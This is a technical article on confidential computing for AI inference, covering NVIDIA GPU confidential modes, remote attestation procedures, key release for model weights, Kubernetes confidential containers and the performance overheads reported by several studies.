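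In confidential mode, the GPU divides its memory into a large compute protected region and a small unprotected one. A hardware firewall blocks the host from the protected region and from most control registers. Once a GPU computing unit has accessed the protected region, the hardware prevents it from accessing memory outside that region, so a faulty or malicious GPU program cannot simply write secrets where the host can read them. Data leaves the protected region through engines that encrypt it.

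Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time, as a hostile host might. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned non-zero values. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned something else. The host needs some registers to manage the card, but what most of these do is not publicly documented, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

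An administrator might try to bypass the firewall through the server's separate management controller, which is used for remote maintenance, or the chip's test port, which is used for debugging. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that in this mode the GPU disables its test port and limits the management controller to basic health information. The GPU also turns off performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on while leaving encryption active, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a customer who checks will notice.

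The driver also sends commands to the GPU. Many go to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU that runs NVIDIA's firmware and manages the GPU's resources. These commands travel through shared memory too, with their contents encrypted. A second small processor, SEC2, verifies signed commands and erases memory that a program has finished with.

All of this depends on keys that the host does not have. The VM and the GPU create them at the start of each session:

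1. As the GPU starts, each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's firmware before running it.
2. The driver in the VM and the firmware on the GSP perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. They use an industry protocol called SPDM.
3. Both sides derive 44 keys from this secret. The copy engines use 32 of them: eight engines, two directions, and separate keys for ordinary programs and for the operating system. The GSP and SEC2 use six each.
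4. The VM checks the GPU's attestation, and someone then marks the GPU as ready. Until that happens, the driver refuses to run any work.

The fourth step matters because a key exchange does not prove which device is at the other end, and a hostile host could place an imitation GPU there. Users can also set the ready mark by hand without checking anything, so a GPU that accepts work has not necessarily been attested. The next section describes the check, and a later one describes an attack that forged its evidence.

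When the session ends, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before the next customer can use it.

### What the host can still observe

The encryption covers the contents of commands but not all the information about them. Gu and colleagues found that the shared memory holding GSP commands also contains unencrypted headers and a table of addresses. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker on the host can find the table by scanning memory for a page that points to itself. The headers let the attacker track when the driver sends commands and sometimes infer their type.

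The attacker can also change the markers that show which command comes next. The researchers concluded that this might let a host reorder, repeat or drop commands, though not forge their contents. Some completion signals from SEC2 are unprotected, including those reporting that it has finished erasing memory. Timing also reveals a little about transfer size. Among 4,394 transfers between the VM and the GSP, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

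None of these experiments recovered a prompt or a weight, but they show that the host can learn about the GPU's activity and possibly disrupt it. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers as well. They tested H100s with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so newer versions may behave differently.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its memory

Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory or only block access to it. Asad and Grunseid write that prompts and weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study from the company Phala, describes the memory as "firewalled, not encrypted".

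Neither pair tested whether the GPU encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid took the security guarantees as given, and their list of the boundaries that the hardware encrypts does not include GPU memory. Yin and Wang cite Gu and colleagues, who studied the older H100, and add that a B300 computes at nearly full speed in confidential mode, which is consistent with unencrypted memory. This speed is weak evidence, since server processors also encrypt memory with little delay.

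NVIDIA's release notes offer the clearest evidence on whether the B200 encrypts its memory. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, encrypts its traffic with external memory. The B200 entry describes the same confidential mode in almost the same words but omits that sentence. The most likely explanation is that the B200 blocks access to its memory without encrypting it. This is only an inference from an omission, and a passing reference in NVIDIA's white paper to keys for encrypting "GPU memories" makes the answer less clear. A buyer whose decision depends on this should ask NVIDIA for a written answer about the specific chip.

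The construction of the two products would explain the difference. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board, so someone could tap the wires between them and the GPU. The B200 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips inside the same sealed package as the GPU, which leaves no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe very dense wiring, with a high chance of destroying the chip, according to Gu and colleagues. But an attacker who succeeded would find the weights unencrypted. NVIDIA considers such sophisticated physical attacks out of scope.

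Someone with physical access would probably find the server's ordinary memory easier to attack. The confidential VM keeps its GPU session keys there, along with prompts and weights it has not yet sent to the GPU, so breaking into the VM also defeats the GPU's protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on both PCIe and server memory among NVIDIA's goals. NVIDIA can protect PCIe itself, but protecting server memory depends on the processor's maker, and AMD does not promise it.

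### Several GPUs

When a model is too large for one GPU, its operator splits it across several, which exchange intermediate results for every token. NVIDIA's GPUs send these results over NVLink, a direct connection much faster than PCIe, through switch chips called NVSwitches. The confidential modes differ in how they treat this traffic.

| Mode | GPUs per confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs | What the tenant can attest |
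|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU (Hopper or Blackwell) | 1 | None | The GPU |
| Hopper Protected PCIe | All 8, with 4 switches | Unencrypted | The GPUs and the switch configuration |
| Blackwell multi-GPU | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Encrypted | The GPUs, but not the switch software or routing |

NVIDIA chose not to encrypt NVLink on Hopper because encryption would have slowed it down. In Protected PCIe mode, one customer instead gets all eight GPUs and all four switches in the server, so no other tenant shares the links. NVIDIA's announcement of the mode said that attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. This keeps out other customers and the host's software, but not someone who can tap the NVLink connections inside the server. A customer who needs only two GPUs also has to take all eight.

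Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink, but the feature became available some time after the chips did. NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 describes up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential VM, but the release notes from the same month list support for only one. In the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer later reported encrypted NVLink working on eight B200s with the 590 driver.

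Blackwell also allows several customers to share a server. Yin and Wang tested an eight-GPU B300 machine. The host can divide the machine's switches into partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs. They ran two confidential VMs at once with two GPUs each, and each VM saw only its own GPUs. Data moved between the GPUs in a two-GPU VM at 510 gigabytes per second. A software fault on the host prevented them from testing computation on all eight GPUs.

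Not every software package offers these partitions. NVIDIA's confidential containers package runs protected workloads on the Kubernetes cluster system. Its *Release Notes* list multi-GPU support for the B200 and B300, but only when all the GPUs on a machine are assigned to a single confidential VM. A buyer who wants two or four protected GPUs needs to ask about the provider's software as well as its hardware.

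When customers share the switches, they cannot verify the whole setup. A host program called Fabric Manager sets up the partition before the customer's VM starts. The customer can check the VM, each GPU and the visible state of the links. But Yin and Wang found that the attestation evidence does not identify the Fabric Manager program, its settings or the routing tables it has loaded into the switches, so the customer has to trust the operator for these.

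Yin and Wang do not report an attack that exploits the gap. Because Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, a switch that misrouted it should deliver only ciphertext, provided the GPUs share keys only with the right partners. The host could still disrupt the traffic or observe its volume. Yin and Wang propose signing the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in a VM that customers can attest.

According to NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025, confidential mode is incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. So when a model is spread over several servers, data going from a GPU to another server has to pass through the confidential VM first.

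### Rack-scale systems and bare metal

NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protected area from a server to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's Vera processors, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes them as one security domain. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the processors and NVLink. A model too large for eight GPUs could run inside one protected area. The customer would depend on NVIDIA to protect both the processors and the GPUs, whereas current systems rely on Intel or AMD to protect the processors.

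It is still unclear whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory and whether its attestation covers the routing in the switches. NVIDIA's product page promises memory protection and attestation but doesn't address either point. A prospective buyer should ask about both.

In October 2026, NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, as reported in Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It is meant for AI companies that run their models on dedicated servers in somebody else's data centre. The AI company operates and verifies the whole machine, and the data centre's owner stays outside the trusted boundary. This protects the weights from the owner without a virtual machine.

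### Direct links between the VM and the device

The bounce buffer exists because the GPU cannot access the VM's private memory. A newer approach lets the VM check a device and then give it direct access to that memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is the standard for this. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

In the sequence Gu and colleagues describe, the host starts by assigning the device to the VM. A trusted component on the processor's side verifies the device's identity and firmware over SPDM and passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the device. The processor and the device then encrypt the PCIe traffic between them in hardware, using a standard called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). A memory management unit for devices restricts each device to the memory its VM has opened to it. On Intel machines, the TDX module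 controls the unit's address translations, while AMD hardware checks a protected table of each device's security attributes.

This removes the need to copy data through shared memory and encrypt it in software. It also reduces the risk that a programmer forgets to encrypt something, since the hardware encrypts everything on the link. But the device joins the trusted computing base, so a GPU with faulty firmware could read or damage the VM's private memory, which it cannot do through a bounce buffer.

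Direct links need support from the processor, the GPU, the firmware and the drivers, and any PCIe switch in between has to pass the encrypted traffic through. NVIDIA's white paper lists direct links as an option for Blackwell in one place and as a future feature in another. Gu and colleagues report that, according to its release notes, the 590 driver supported only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned. In May 2026, Yin and Wang still treated direct links as future work. A buyer should therefore plan for bounce buffers unless a provider can demonstrate a working direct link on the exact configuration it sells.

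### Accelerators from other companies

Other companies besides NVIDIA make AI chips, and attaching one to a confidential VM does not automatically protect it. Google announced in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs on TPUs, its own AI chips, inside a hardware-protected environment. The announcement covered only Google's own service, so a customer who rents TPUs directly would need to ask whether the attestation covers the TPU or only the processor next to it. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned to extend an encrypted path for customers' data to its Trainium2 chips. AMD's SEV-TIO is a feature of its server processors, and an AMD Instinct accelerator needs its own matching support before a VM can admit it through SEV-TIO.

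An accelerator without a confidential mode can still be part of a protected system if trusted software controls all access to it. A CPU enclave holds the keys, attests the software on the accelerator's machine, and then sends the data over an encrypted connection. A small hypervisor on that machine decrypts the data, assigns the accelerator to one program and blocks everything else. But the data still crosses from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted, so anyone who taps that link can read it. If the operator wrote the hypervisor, the customer has to trust the operator again.

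Gu and colleagues summarise several attempts to strengthen such bridges. Graviton changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, but its designers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. HIX changed the connection between processor and GPU, but did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. SAGE uses an SGX enclave to verify the software running on an ordinary GPU, so it needs no new hardware.

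A different method hides the data from the accelerator. Most of a model's work is multiplying an input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. The enclave picks a random mask *r*, computes *Wr* in advance, and sends the accelerator only *x* + *r*. The accelerator returns *W*(*x* + *r*), and the enclave subtracts *Wr* to get *Wx*. This keeps *x* hidden from the accelerator as long as the enclave uses each mask only once. But the method exposes the weights to it, and the enclave has to prepare a new mask for every multiplication and perform the model's other operations itself. The method therefore suits small models with public weights better than a large commercial chatbot.

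## How to verify a machine before sending it data or model weights

A customer cannot see from outside whether the protections described so far are switched on. If an operator ran the same chat service on an ordinary virtual machine, customers would connect to the same address and get the same answers. Attestation lets a customer distinguish a protected machine from an ordinary one, but it takes several checks. A valid signature on the attestation report proves little on its own, because an attacker can rent a genuine machine and run a malicious program on it.

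### The roles

*RFC 9334*, the reference document on remote attestation from the IETF, an internet standards body, defines three main roles. The attester is the machine being verified, and it supplies signed evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result, which the relying party uses to decide whether to hand over data or a key. The verifier relies on two other roles. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the chip's signing key, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements of approved software for comparison.

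One party can fill several roles. A clinic that checks a server's evidence with its own software is both verifier and relying party. If the roles are separate, the messages can take either of two routes. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the machine's evidence to the verifier. In the passport model, the machine first gets a result from the verifier and then sends it to many relying parties, who need to check that it has not expired.

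A GPU server is what the IETF calls a composite device, because its parts produce separate evidence. The confidential VM acts as lead attester, collecting the GPU's evidence and passing it on with its own.

### The procedure in order

1. Send a fresh random number, called a nonce. The machine must include it in its signed evidence, which proves that it signed after the request. Without a nonce, an operator could record good evidence, restart the machine with different software and replay the recording. A timestamp is often no substitute, because many TEEs have to take the time from the untrusted host.

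2. Receive evidence from both the processor and the GPU. On AMD machines, the Secure Processor signs a report of about a kilobyte. On Intel machines, the processor first produces a report for use within the machine. A dedicated SGX enclave checks it and signs a version for outsiders, called a quote. The GPU signs its own report. A customer who accepts the processor's evidence alone may be sending prompts to a GPU with confidential mode switched off, whose memory the host can read.

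3. Check the signatures up to the manufacturer. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, the family key signs a key for each chip, and the chip's key signs the report. NVIDIA's chain has five certificates. Without this check, any program could make up a report with the right values in it. The client also needs its own stored copy of the root certificate. If it downloads the root each time, an attacker on the network can substitute a false one and sign anything beneath it.

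4. Check firmware versions and revocation. A host can deliberately run old firmware with a known hole, so the customer sets a minimum version. AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, which prevents old firmware from signing as new. Just after an update, a machine may still sign under the old version while AMD issues new certificates, so a strict minimum can briefly reject a good machine. The client must also ask whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate. Otherwise it may accept evidence forged with a stolen key, a problem that the section on hardware attacks covers.

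5. Compare the measurements and settings with the expected values. Without this comparison, the operator can run a program that copies every prompt, inside a perfectly genuine TEE. The settings matter too: a VM in debug mode can have a valid signature and the right measurement while the host inspects its memory. On TDX, the client must check the run-time registers as well as the launch measurement. For the GPU, the client compares driver and firmware measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and checks that secure boot is on and debugging is off.

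6. Confirm that the encryption key belongs to the attested machine. The VM generates a key pair, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and puts the hash in a 64-byte field that the report reserves for the guest's own data. The client recomputes the hash from the key at the other end of its connection. Without this step, an operator's front-end server could fetch good evidence from a protected machine, show it to the client, and read everything the client then sends.

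7. Send the data, encrypted so that only the holder of that key can read it. If any earlier step fails, or the verifier doesn't answer, the client should send nothing. A client that carries on without an answer lets an attacker defeat the whole procedure by blocking the verifier.

The sixth step is easy to overlook because the evidence looks complete without it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that evidence establishes the properties of an environment, but the client still needs proof that this environment is the endpoint receiving its data.

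Matching nonces in the processor and GPU reports show that both reports are new, but not that the GPU is attached to the VM. The documentation for Intel's attestation service even allows for a GPU on another server. The customer therefore relies on the measured software in the VM to report on the GPU that the VM uses.

AMD's report also lists settings that a cautious customer can require. According to Asad and colleagues, these include whether the machine hides ciphertext from the host, whether it tested its memory for aliased addresses at boot, and which fixes for known vulnerabilities are active. A guest's launch policy can also forbid the hypervisor from moving the guest's pages, an option AMD added after researchers used such moves to extract information from ciphertext.

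These steps do not reveal who can physically touch the machine. The IETF notes that a verifier can be limited to accepting specific devices, such as those in a building the customer controls, rather than every device a manufacturer has made. AMD offers cloud companies an alternative signing key that conceals the chip's identity, so a customer who wants to accept only specific AMD machines needs to ask for reports signed with the chip's own key.

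### Who should do the checking

A customer can run their own verifier or use someone else's. The table shows who checks what and whose verdict the customer depends on. Either way, the customer also depends on the manufacturers' certificates.

| Option | Who checks the processor | Who checks the GPU | Who could approve a bad machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own verifier | The customer | The customer, with NVIDIA's reference data | Nobody else |
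| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | Confirm with NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | Usually NVIDIA | Intel or NVIDIA |
| A cloud provider's service | The provider | Depends on the service | The machine's operator |

Customers have the most control when they run their own verifier, but they have to keep it correct as attestation report formats change. Newer AMD chips, for instance, lay out their firmware versions differently from older ones. Customers also still depend on NVIDIA for the GPU's reference values and revocation status.

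NRAS receives a GPU's evidence and returns a signed token with the results. NVIDIA runs the service in its own attested enclave. According to its privacy notice, the service collects IP addresses and unique GPU identities. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* calls this option the most secure. A local verifier uses the same reference and revocation data, so the main difference is whose software evaluates the evidence.

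NVIDIA's sources leave it unclear whether NRAS checks the processor as well as the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes NRAS as verifying the GPU's report combined with the processor's measurements. The service's introduction mentions only GPU evidence, and that is all Intel sends to it.

Intel Trust Authority checks TDX evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service (NRAS). The customer gets one token, which contains NVIDIA's token and covers up to eight GPUs (Intel, 2026). If NRAS is down, Intel issues no token, and if NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before it responds. An outage at NVIDIA can therefore prevent a provider from bringing new machines into service. Intel offers a local GPU verifier to reduce this dependence, but it still fetches reference data from NVIDIA.

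A cloud provider's verification service is a poor choice for a customer who wants protection from that provider, because a dishonest verifier can approve any machine. The customer could ask the verifier to attest itself first, as the IETF suggests, or ask for the raw evidence and check it independently. A standard format for attestation results would make services easier to compare. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose one for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

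A pass from any attestation service may mean only that the hardware is genuine and its firmware is current. A general service does not come with the expected measurement of the customer's inference program, so the customer has to either supply it in a policy or compare it with the measurement in the token.

### From a hash to readable code

A matching measurement is only as useful as the customer's knowledge of the software it represents. A provider can publish a list of approved hashes, and a client can confirm that the server matches one, even if nobody outside the company knows what the program does. *Dstack* (2025), a design for running containers in TEEs, describes the risk that a developer deploys something different from the published source, or that an attacker inserts malicious code during the build.

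A reproducible build closes this gap for published code. The same source, compiled with the same tools and settings, always produces the same bytes. The provider publishes the source, an independent expert reads it, builds it and calculates the measurement, and customers compare that value with the one in the evidence. A few experts can do this for everyone. But every stage of the build has to be reproducible, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three: compiling the program, packing it into a container image, and packaging that image for the TEE.

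Most projects fail this test. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 TEE applications from two cloud marketplaces and a public list of SGX software. Only 27 offered both the source code and a reference to compare it with. The researchers reproduced the measurements of ten, but for three of these they first needed missing information from the developers. The sample is mostly SGX projects and includes academic prototypes, so the failure rate for current AI services may differ.

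The causes of irreproducible builds were often mundane. One Microsoft framework produced the right measurement only when the researchers built it in a folder with the same path as Microsoft's. Two database and web server packages generated a new certificate during each build, which changed the hash. The blockchain platform Secret Network signs its SGX program with an undisclosed key, so outsiders can read the source but can't confirm that the deployed program matches it. Projects that used build tools such as Nix, Bazel or Yocto, which fix the exact version of every component, did better, with three of seven reproducible. Ten of the twelve developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they did not consider or prioritise reproducibility.

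With an attested build, the customer doesn't need to rebuild the software to check it. The compiler runs inside a TEE, which signs a statement that a certain version of the source produced a certain output. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes such a system, which also records the dependencies and tools. The customer then has to trust the TEE's manufacturer and the build system's own image, which outsiders can reproduce.

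The same method can work for secret source code. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the builder certifies that source with a given hash produces a program with a given measurement, without revealing the source or the program. Somebody still has to read the source, so the certificate is useful if an auditor the customer trusts has reviewed the version with that hash.

A provider could publish good code and run it for most customers, but give one targeted customer a different program and a matching "expected" hash. If clients accept only hashes that appear in a public log whose entries nobody can delete, the provider has to log that program where everyone can see the entry. This leaves a record that researchers can investigate, although it cannot prevent a bad release.

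A customer who does not want to track every release can instead check who authorised the one being launched. An AMD report can identify the key that approved the launch, and the client can accept any image approved with that key. The customer must then trust the signer with all future versions.

### How often to check

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests afterward. This suits a model owner who needs to release a key once, before the server loads the weights. The startup check does not protect a customer who connects later, because someone else performed it and the customer may reach a different machine.

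A client that sends prompts should therefore check the machine on every new connection, using the sixth step to tie the connection to the evidence. A service with hundreds of machines can reduce this work by having one attested component check them all. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a certificate service that verifies each machine and signs a list of approved keys. Clients verify the signature on the list and a recent proof of freshness, but they must also trust the certificate service.

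Repeating the check for every request detects a restart or a switch to another machine, but not an intruder who has broken into the running program. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of changes that ordinary attestation misses: an attacker replaces the model weights after the measurement, or redirects requests to a smaller model in the same VM.

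Their system, EVOLVE, addresses this by monitoring the program's memory writes and some of its jumps between functions. For each request, it produces signed evidence that links the input, the output and the model that ran. Requests took on average 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. The prototype runs on Intel processors, and these tests did not include a large language model on a GPU, so EVOLVE is not yet an option for a chat service.

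### Example: sending weights to somebody else's data centre

Suppose a company licenses a medical model it trained to a hospital group, which will run the model in its own data centre. The company wants the hospitals to use the model but not copy it. The steps below combine the designs in Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* and the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

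1. The model owner prepares a software image that can load and run the model but contains no secrets. It reviews the source, builds the image and records the expected measurement.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted files to the hospitals' storage.
3. The owner gives the decryption key to a key broker, a program that releases keys according to a policy. The policy lists the approved image, its start-up arguments, the minimum firmware versions and the required GPU results.
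4. The hospitals start the image in a confidential VM. The VM generates a temporary key pair and contacts the broker, which replies with a nonce.
5. The VM returns its evidence and the GPU's, including a hash of the nonce and its temporary public key.
6. The broker carries out the checks described above. If they all pass, it encrypts the decryption key with the VM's temporary public key and sends it.
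7. The VM recovers the key, decrypts the weights in private memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted channel.

The encrypted weights and their key are together only inside the VM. The table shows what happens if a dishonest data centre administrator tries to get the weights.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the files from storage | The administrator gets ciphertext, and can keep it in case the key leaks later |
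| Change the software so that it writes the weights to disk | The measurement changes and the broker refuses the key |
| Start the approved image with different arguments | The broker refuses, if the policy covers arguments |
| Start the approved image in debug mode | The broker refuses, if the policy forbids debugging |
| Start an old approved image with a known security hole | The broker releases the key, unless the owner has removed that version from the policy |
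| Dump the running VM's memory from the host | The administrator gets ciphertext |
| Exploit a bug in the running inference server | The weights may leak |
| Ask many questions and train an imitation on the answers | This can work, unless the owner limits or monitors queries |
| Attack the memory or the chip physically | This may work, depending on the hardware |

An old software image with a known vulnerability is an easy threat to miss. In an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", the administrator runs genuine software that was once approved, breaks into it through the vulnerability and waits for the broker to send the key. Updating the software does not help if the broker still accepts the earlier version, so the owner has to withdraw approval for each flawed release.

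Withdrawing approval affects only future requests for the key. A VM that already has it can keep running until the data centre operator decides to stop it. Key release also does not protect unencrypted copies on the model owner's own servers.

The owner also has to decide where to run the broker. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient place if the owner already stores its keys there, but an intruder who takes over the owner's cloud account can rewrite the policy and decrypt the weights. Running the broker on the owner's machine avoids this, but the owner then has to secure that machine and its network connection. The owner also has to write or obtain software that validates evidence correctly, because an error in validation would defeat the scheme.

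A third possibility is to generate and keep the key inside the inference TEE, as RAND recommends for its two highest security levels. This is hard to build because some TEEs cannot safely store a key across restarts. Wherever the broker runs, it should log each key release. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

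### Containers under Kubernetes

Many companies run their AI services on Kubernetes, which distributes programs across a cluster of machines called nodes. The programs come packaged with their libraries as containers, and Kubernetes starts them in small groups called pods. A control plane assigns pods to nodes and normally also issues the identities that pods use to fetch passwords and keys, so whoever controls it can give a malicious pod another pod's identity.

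Confidential Containers, an open-source project, puts each pod in its own small confidential VM and bases key release on attestation instead. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the sequence:

1. An attestation agent in the pod's VM contacts the Key Broker Service and sends it evidence from the processor and GPU.
2. The broker forwards the evidence to an Attestation Service, which compares it with stored reference values and can pass the GPU's part to NRAS.
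3. If the evidence is acceptable, the broker returns a token, which the agent uses to request the key.
4. The broker delivers the key to another program in the VM, the Confidential Data Hub, which makes it available to the container.

In the IETF's terms, the pod's VM is the attester, the Attestation Service is the verifier, and the Key Broker Service is the relying party.

The host and its hypervisor stay outside the trusted computing base, but the customer must trust more software than in a single hand-built VM. This software includes the VM's operating system, the attestation agent and the data hub, as well as the broker, the verifier and the store of reference values outside the VM. The project supplies the broker and verifier together as Trustee, and NVIDIA's documentation requires them to run in a trusted environment. If the data centre in the weights example ran Trustee on its own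 ordinary servers, its administrators could read the keys or add their own software to the approved list.

Containers also complicate measurement. The VM downloads the container only after it has started, too late for the launch measurement. The C8s design, from the company Confidential AI, offers three remedies:

- The VM's measured configuration can list the exact container images that it may run. This gives the strongest proof, but each new version changes the measurement.
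- The measured configuration can contain the customer's public key, and the VM then runs only images that the customer has signed. The measurement stays the same when the customer updates the program.
- The customer can encrypt the container image and have the broker release its key only to an approved VM. This hides the program from the host, but does not prove to outsiders which program is running.

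A company can instead put a whole node in one confidential VM and run many pods inside it. All the pods then share one launch measurement. Confidential AI found that a broker relying on this measurement alone would let any pod fetch another pod's secrets. It therefore had to add a separate proof of each pod's identity, and the customer must trust the node software that produces this proof.

Only the Linux kernel separates pods on the same confidential node, so a kernel flaw could expose one customer's data to another. Asad and colleagues recommend at most one customer per node where strict separation matters. Pods on the same node can share a GPU, whereas a pod in its own VM needs a whole GPU or a whole hardware partition of one. Separate VMs suit a service that hosts several customers' programs, while a company that runs only its own model may prefer a shared node.

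## What the protection costs in speed and money

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own computation, so the overall slowdown depends on how often the software sends data or commands over the encrypted path between the confidential VM and the GPU. Published throughput losses for language models range from about 1 percent to about 50 percent.

### Computing is cheap and crossing is expensive

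Yin and Wang measured computation and data transfer on a B300 GPU. With protection on, multiplying large matrices was 0.2% slower, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications that needed no contact with the CPU took 0.12% longer. Copying data from the VM to the GPU slowed from 55.48 to 11.26 gigabytes per second.

That transfer rate applies to one context, CUDA's term for a program's session with a GPU. Programs normally run several streams of copies in parallel within a context, but in confidential mode sixteen streams moved small items no faster than one. Opening more contexts helped, and separate processes together reached 34 gigabytes per second. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, and that a core can encrypt at most about 14 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang doubt that encryption speed is the limit, because disabling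 the processor's widest encryption instructions reduced bandwidth by only 3.4 percent. They attribute the limit to the GPU's small number of secure copy channels.

Low bandwidth mostly affects loading a model, because a chat service moves only a few kilobytes per token. The number of crossings matters more while the model writes. The model works in decode steps, each of which adds one token to every answer in progress. During a step, the processor launches many kernels (small GPU programs, such as one matrix multiplication) and then reads back the chosen tokens. Each launch takes longer in confidential mode. Normally the server can also request a copy of the tokens and carry on working, but in confidential mode the request blocks until the copy is finished, and the GPU may sit idle in the meantime.

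### A decode step, launch by launch

Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a decode step of a 36-layer model serving eight requests, with about 181 kernel launches per step. They ran it first with separate launches and then with a CUDA graph, which records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command.

| Microseconds per step | Normal | Confidential | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
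| 181 separate launches | 2,644 | 6,358 | 3,714 (2.41 times as long) |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 89 (1.04 times as long) |

The graph removes almost the entire penalty, so the separate launches must have caused it. It is less clear how much time each launch adds. A launch measured in isolation took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid conclude that the penalty is 12 microseconds per launch. For this test, that gives 2,172 microseconds, which is only 58 percent of the increase.

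The other 1,542 microseconds probably arose because launches took longer in the test than they did in isolation. In normal mode, the processor takes about 620 microseconds to send 181 launches, and it can do this while the GPU performs about 2,500 microseconds of computation. In confidential mode, the GPU apparently finished each kernel and waited for the next launch. If so, dividing the step time by the number of launches gives about 35 microseconds per launch.

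Other measurements make that figure plausible. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a floor, and measured about 31 microseconds per launch on a machine configured for eight GPUs. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured an increase on a B300 from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, or from 14 to 55 if the program waited for each result. But nobody has traced the missing time in the decode test itself, so a forecast based on the 12-microsecond figure is best treated as a minimum.

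The same pattern appears on the older H100. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) found that kernels ran only 0.48 percent longer on average, but launching them took 1.42 times as long. The extra launch time slowed programs with many short kernels, because only long-running kernels could hide it.

Asad and Grunseid also tested their rule on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. Confidential mode lengthened each step by 2.28 milliseconds, which matches the rule's prediction for the roughly 185 launches that vLLM still makes because it splits its graphs at every attention layer. This match is limited support for the rule, which fell well short in their own test program. Yin and Wang profiled vLLM with a different model and a heavier load, and traced 1,545 of 1,561 milliseconds of slowdown to small copies,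 about six per step, which took 44 times as long as normal. Launches and copies both cross the encrypted path but need different fixes, so operators should profile their own servers before choosing one.

### Why the published figures disagree

The table compares the main results for Blackwell GPUs. SGLang is another open-source inference server, and the patched version has changes for confidential mode. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only part of its weights for each token.

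| Study | GPUs | Software and workload | Runs per result | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | 4 or 8 B200 | Patched SGLang, 229-billion-parameter MoE, 32 requests at once | 5 | 1.5% on 4 GPUs, 2.8–3.6% on 8 |
| Asad and Grunseid, stock | 1 B200 | Unpatched SGLang, 8-billion-parameter model, 16–64 requests | Not stated | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Default vLLM, models of 26–35 billion parameters | 1 | 13–28% |
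| NVIDIA | B300 server | Patched SGLang, 397-billion-parameter MoE, 4–256 requests | Not stated | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Default vLLM, Kimi K2.6, 1–32 requests | Usually 1 | 30–48% |

Everyone who published these results works for a company that sells confidential computing: Confidential AI, Phala, NVIDIA or Tinfoil, which runs AI models in TEEs. They have a commercial reason to show that the overhead is low or that they know how to reduce it. Still, several reported large performance losses, and their results are consistent once you account for differences in software.

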